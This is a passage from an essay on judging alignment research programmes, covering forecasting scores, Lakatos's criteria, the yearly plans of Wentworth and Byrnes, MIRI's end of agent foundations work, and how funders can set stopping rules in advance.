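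People need a scoring rule to grade a whole list of predictions. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is a poor rule, since it would give Christiano and Yudkowsky the same score on the Olympiad. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Christiano scores (1 − 0.08)², or about 0.85, and Yudkowsky scores (1 − 0.16)², or about 0.71.

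The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting *q* = *p*. The logarithmic score, which adds up bits as Christiano did, has the same property but penalizes overconfidence much more. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that happens loses 6.6 bits, and one who gives it 0% loses infinitely many, which later forecasts can't offset.

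Theorists can make predictions about their theories even when they will have nothing to observe for years. They can predict whether someone will prove a conjecture, or whether a definition will fit the next five cases a sceptic chooses. Gillen and Harwood's guess about an automated proof of the natural latents conjecture turned out well, but they didn't give a probability, so nobody can say how much credit they deserve.

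The author should publish the full list of predictions with their dates and leave the failures on it. The list should note which predictions are related, because ten forecasts that depend on the same assumption may succeed or fail together and should count for little more than one. It should also include some predictions on which the framework and its rivals differ by a lot, since it would take about 20 bets like the one on the Olympiad to produce one bit of evidence on average.

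## Deciding whether to continue, change or stop a line of research

Researchers who publish predictions will get some wrong, but a single wrong prediction rarely settles whether they should carry on. In 1970 the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging a research programme by how its members revise it over time. He thought every programme has a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by other assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. A programme is progressive if these adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only protect the core.

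Nineteenth-century astronomers twice kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet to explain an orbit that didn't fit it. They did this first for Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune within about a degree of the calculated position. Some then proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain the oddity in Mercury's orbit, and searched for it for decades without success. Claiming that Vulcan was too faint for any telescope would have protected the theory without predicting anything.

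### Confirmation without experiments

Alignment theorists usually can't confirm a theory by observing something it predicts, so they have to rely on proofs, critics and later events. When a theorist changes a definition because a proof has failed, the new definition should do more than recover the lost theorem. Lorell's repair of the resampling theorem modestly passes this test, since it also covered mediation. But almost any definition has some new consequences, so the theorems that count most are those somebody had wanted beforehand, like the properties of a good reasoner that people had proposed long before logical induction.

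Critics' objections provide a similar test. A revision that answers only the objection that prompted it may be a patch. A revision is more impressive if it also answers a later objection that the theorist had not heard when making it.

Plans, like theories, can be checked against later events. A researcher who postpones a deadline, chooses an easier goal or stops promising a certain kind of feedback may have good reasons, but each change makes it harder for the plan to fail. Readers can notice this only if they can compare versions of the plan. John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes have both made this possible by publishing yearly reviews of their own work.

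### Wentworth's yearly plans

In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth proposed to clear up the basic confusions about agents and then build an AI system that learns and pursues human values. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time, although he expected AGI in about 10 to 15 years. He was optimistic because he expected alignment to become a mature field, with agreed questions and tools, within about five years. He most wanted a tool that would measure the concepts in any system as a thermometer measures temperature, and he hoped to demonstrate efficient algorithms for this in the first half of 2022.

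He wrote in the next instalment, *The Plan* (2022), that this "basically didn't happen". Attempts to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, had failed, though an experiment on a small image network had gone well. Theory had moved faster than he expected and application slower. He called this a potential red flag for theory losing touch with reality, but the gap was still too small to worry him much. He also said he had privately expected the plan to take eight years, about three for the core theory and five for making it work in practice.

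*The Plan* (2023) reported a real advance. Wentworth's earlier theorems had required infinite systems and a particular kind of probabilistic model, and had handled approximation badly, but natural latents removed all three restrictions. To keep the theory grounded in reality, he and Lorell talked through awkward cases, such as a simulated solid object that the computer might store as linked particles, as cells that light up, or as a mesh that keeps changing. If an idea seemed workable, they coded a toy model in a few days. They also hoped to turn a success with image generators into a simple product, so that they could judge from the market how well the theory worked.

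Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor that was meant to let users change a network's natural latents, for example to move a person's head. It did not work very well, and the failure taught them little. *The Plan* (2024) calls the project "a pretty major mistake". Several weeks of applying the theory to fluids had also produced nothing notable. Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon mature, and put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and Lorell estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to be on track.

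By the end of 2025, Wentworth and his collaborators had moved on from natural latents to looking for an unknown "next foothold". *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) lists what the theory can't yet do. The theory helps identify which information a high-level description must contain, but is much less help in working out how to represent that information, what laws connect the variables, or how to fill in realistic small-scale detail.

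| What Wentworth expected | When | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for extracting concepts | First half of 2022 | Missed the date; the later image editor failed too |
| The core theory | About 2024 | One major piece exists, and the search for the next is wide open |
| A mature field of alignment | About 2026 | Wentworth largely gave up this hope in 2024 |
| Market feedback on the theory | After a success with image generators | No product |

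In 2022 Wentworth stopped treating human values as the only alignment target worth considering and decided to look for whichever target an AI system's own concepts express most naturally. His daily work did not change, and he kept his focus on abstraction. He chooses problems that block many different plans, so that they are still worth solving when the plan changes. This is a sensible hedge, but it also means that abandoning a plan never counts as evidence that he chose the wrong problem.

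The mathematics has been progressive by Lakatos's standard. Natural latents removed old restrictions, gave a new guarantee about translation between minds, and led to a conjecture that Lorell proved in 2026 and others then refined. The programme's claims about real AI systems have gained much less. When a commenter asked in 2024 about the red flag of two years earlier, Wentworth replied that moving from theory to practice had been about as hard as expected. That is a fair answer about application, for which he had allowed five years, but it doesn't explain why the core theory, which he had expected to take three, still had such large gaps after four.

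The description of feedback also changed. The 2025 update doesn't mention a product, and the only feedback it describes is checking the mathematics against ordinary physical systems. The theorists do this checking themselves, whereas customers could have rejected the image editor without knowing any of the theory.

Wentworth published a rule for changing course. He has said since 2021 that he would shift strategy a lot once AGI was about 18 to 24 months away, because he would need roughly that long to put something together from whatever theory existed. But the rule depends on his own forecast. In 2024 he thought that AI able to improve itself broadly was either about ten years away or two to three years away, and two years is already within the 18-to-24-month threshold. The 2025 update gives no new estimate, and a commenter asked for one. The rule also covers only lack of time, so it gives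 him no criterion for stopping if the theory is wrong.

### Byrnes's review of 2025

Byrnes works from a different assumption. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he guesses that language models will stop improving before they reach AGI, by his demanding definition, and that someone will eventually build a system that learns the way the human brain does. By the end of 2024 he had sketched how compassion and the urge to follow norms might work in the brain, and he planned to apply this to alignment in 2025.

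Byrnes carried out the plan, an experience he compares to wading through waist-deep mud. He examined two kinds of solution. Developers could give an AI system particular desires, such as a desire to follow the law, but he worries about what happens to those desires as the system keeps learning and forms new concepts. They could instead base its rewards on human social instincts, but those instincts may produce decent behaviour only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives in a society where no one is too powerful. He now thinks both have "severe issues", which may be insoluble, and he has no better idea.

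Byrnes's main evidence of progress is a long list of things he learned during the year. An outsider can't easily judge such a list, but his review also records corrections that came from other people. A colleague found a critical mistake in a draft about social drives, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote it completely. A reader's patient, sceptical questions led to two more essays. He also explains that alignment goes more slowly for him than neuroscience because in neuroscience experiments already exist and every question certainly has an answer.

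For 2026, Byrnes planned to solve the problem or make progress on it, or else to prove or make progress on proving that no solution exists. Including impossibility is good practice because it gives the work a second way to finish. But "make progress" has no date or measure, so the plan could hardly fail. The most obvious event that would end the programme is a language model reaching AGI, and by then it would be too late to do anything else. Byrnes would need an earlier signal, such as a language model completing a specific task that he expected none ever to manage. He partly defends the work as insurance, since few people are preparing for brain-like systems, and preparing can be worthwhile even if such systems are unlikely. But how much time he should give it still depends on how unlikely they are. He ends by inviting anyone who thinks he should spend 2026 differently to make the case.

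### Why MIRI turned away from alignment research

MIRI gave up agent foundations and another research programme, which began in 2017. That year, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff had come to think AGI was closer. The 2017 programme was an engineering-heavy attempt to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual way of training neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work.

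Soares did not know whether the project failed because MIRI carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was flawed. The cause matters because another team might succeed if the first was careless, but nobody should repeat an attempt based on a false theory. MIRI kept most of this research private, so outsiders could neither identify the cause nor apply Lakatos's criterion to the work.

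Agent foundations research continued on a smaller scale. The 2020 statement described Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false.

MIRI (2024) announced in January that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, because it had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and because the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously in 2023 than it had expected. It added that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI".

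The agent foundations team left that June. MIRI wrote in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic about such work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes", and it also credited the team with "some stellar work". A MIRI employee later gave the personal view that agent foundations had been "a slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become basic to wider discussions of agency. The same employee said a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

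The praise and the pessimism are compatible because MIRI was measuring progress against a deadline. A theory that needs decades of work will come too late if AGI is ten years away, however good the early results are. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was 9 years away. Lack of progress and lack of time both contributed to the decision, so it is only weak evidence that agent foundations had drifted. Another reason was Soares and Yudkowsky's view that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment.

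In 2021, Wentworth had offered another explanation for the slow progress, that MIRI was asking slightly wrong questions. MIRI had studied self-copying agents by treating them as proof systems that prove things about their successors. Wentworth would have treated them as a simple model of evolution and checked the model against real organisms. He expected a general theory of agents to be easier to find because biology, economics and machine learning all provide data for it. His own pace since then gives this explanation little support, though he may still be right about the questions.

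MIRI's decision had critics inside and outside the organisation. One member of staff argued in a note to the January announcement that MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term was in research. In the discussion under MIRI's June newsletter, a reader pointed out that a pause in AI development is useful only if somebody does the research it makes time for. Someone, apparently a member of staff, replied that MIRI still paid for some alignment research, but its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, then talked to the team and concluded that the team would be better off in an organisation that believed in its work. Someone else asked for a post-mortem.

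### Stopping too early and stopping too late

A commenter on the January announcement thought that MIRI was giving up on theory too soon. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions, much as nineteenth-century physicists all took absolute rest for granted and so spent decades looking for the ether. The commenter added that conceptual progress often looks to outsiders like one person working on something odd, until a finished work suddenly makes sense to everyone, as happened with Newton, Darwin and Einstein.

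Lakatos also knew that research programmes can recover after long periods of little success. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's is about 35.5, and more careful measurements did not bring it closer to a whole number. About a century later, scientists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture in which about 76% of the atoms weigh 35 units and 24% weigh 37, giving an average of about 35.5. A funder who dropped Prout's idea in 1860 would have had good reasons to do so, but would still have missed something important.

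But failed programmes also go through long periods without results, and they never recover. Suppose that 80% of sound theories and 95% of drifting ones have nothing to show outsiders after ten years. If a theory began with a 10% chance of being sound, ten years with nothing to show lower this only to about 9%. The defenders of slow theory are right that a lack of results proves little, but neither that lack nor memorable successes like Einstein's should raise the estimate.

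The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's criterion sets no time limit, so no one can use it to decide when to stop. Lakatos answered that a scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme if they are honest about the risk, but that research foundations should refuse to fund it. This leaves the decision to funders, who can withdraw support too early or too late.

A funder who stops a sound programme may lose its results for good. Alignment researchers seldom build on one another's work, so perhaps nobody will take it over, and if the work takes many years that must run in sequence, a later restart may not leave enough time to finish. Supporting a drifting programme for a decade wastes money and the best years of several careers, which could have gone to other work.

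Some invented numbers show how to weigh these mistakes. Suppose there are many ten-year programmes to choose from, each costs one unit of money a year, and one in ten is sound and will succeed if it runs to the end. If the funder pays for all ten years every time, each success costs 100 units. Now suppose the funder checks each programme after three years, and 80% of the sound ones pass but only 30% of the drifting ones. The average cost of a programme falls to

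3 + 7 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 5.45

and its chance of success falls to 8%, so each success costs about 68 units. The funder wrongly stops one sound programme in five, yet gets almost half as many successes again for the same money.

The result reverses if sound programmes are no more likely to pass the check than unsound ones. If only 30% of each kind pass, each success costs 170 units, and the funder would have done better without the check. With these numbers, the check is worth making only if more than about 53% of sound programmes would pass it.

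The slow development of some successful theories is a reason to choose checks carefully. Demanding a working product from a theorist after three years would stop a lot of sound work. It is more reasonable to ask for a conjecture that could have failed, or a result that somebody outside the group has used. The case for stopping early also assumes that the funder has other good programmes to pay for. If there are hardly any, the money saved is worth much less.

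### What to write down beforehand

Researchers and funders can agree on most of this before the work starts, when neither side has years of effort to defend. The table gives an invented example for a theory of concepts like Wentworth's.

| To write down | Example |
|---|---|
| An intermediate result, with a date and a probability | By 31 December 2027, the theory identifies objects inside a trained image network more reliably than a named existing method, on images chosen by a sceptic (60%) |
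| A reason to change course | New theorems arrive on time, but the test on the network fails |
| A result that would end the work | Other researchers learn to translate networks' concepts reliably without any such theory |
| Who decides, and how fast | The funder, within six weeks, after two outsiders named at the start report on the test |

How much a failed forecast should count against a line of research depends on the probability the researcher gave it. A forecast made with 60% confidence will often fail, so one failure is no reason to stop. If a well-calibrated researcher makes three independent forecasts at 60%, the chance that all three fail is 0.4³, or about 6%, so three failures suggest that the researcher is wrong about something important.

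A result should end a research programme only if it threatens the programme's core. Wentworth's core claim is that most plans for alignment will get stuck without an understanding of abstraction, so the strongest evidence against it would be a plan that succeeded without that understanding. For a purely mathematical programme, the result could be a proof that no definition meets all the requirements. The researcher may then want to reply that some requirements were unnecessary, so they should mark the essential ones in advance.

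Researchers understand their own work best but have the most to lose by stopping, while funders may not understand it well enough to judge. So it makes sense for the researcher to propose the test, outsiders to judge whether the work passed, and the funder to decide on funding. The funder can allow one extension if the researcher asks before the deadline and gives a written reason and a new date.

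The decision needs its own deadline, because a drawn-out process can use up research time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) reports that dealing with the process that ended MIRI's agent foundations team, and later applying for grants and jobs, took up much of his research time in the first half of that year. The funder should also set aside a few months' pay for writing up what failed. The write-up should include the researcher's best guess at whether the theory, the execution or the difficulty of the problem was to blame, so that the next team can decide whether to try again.
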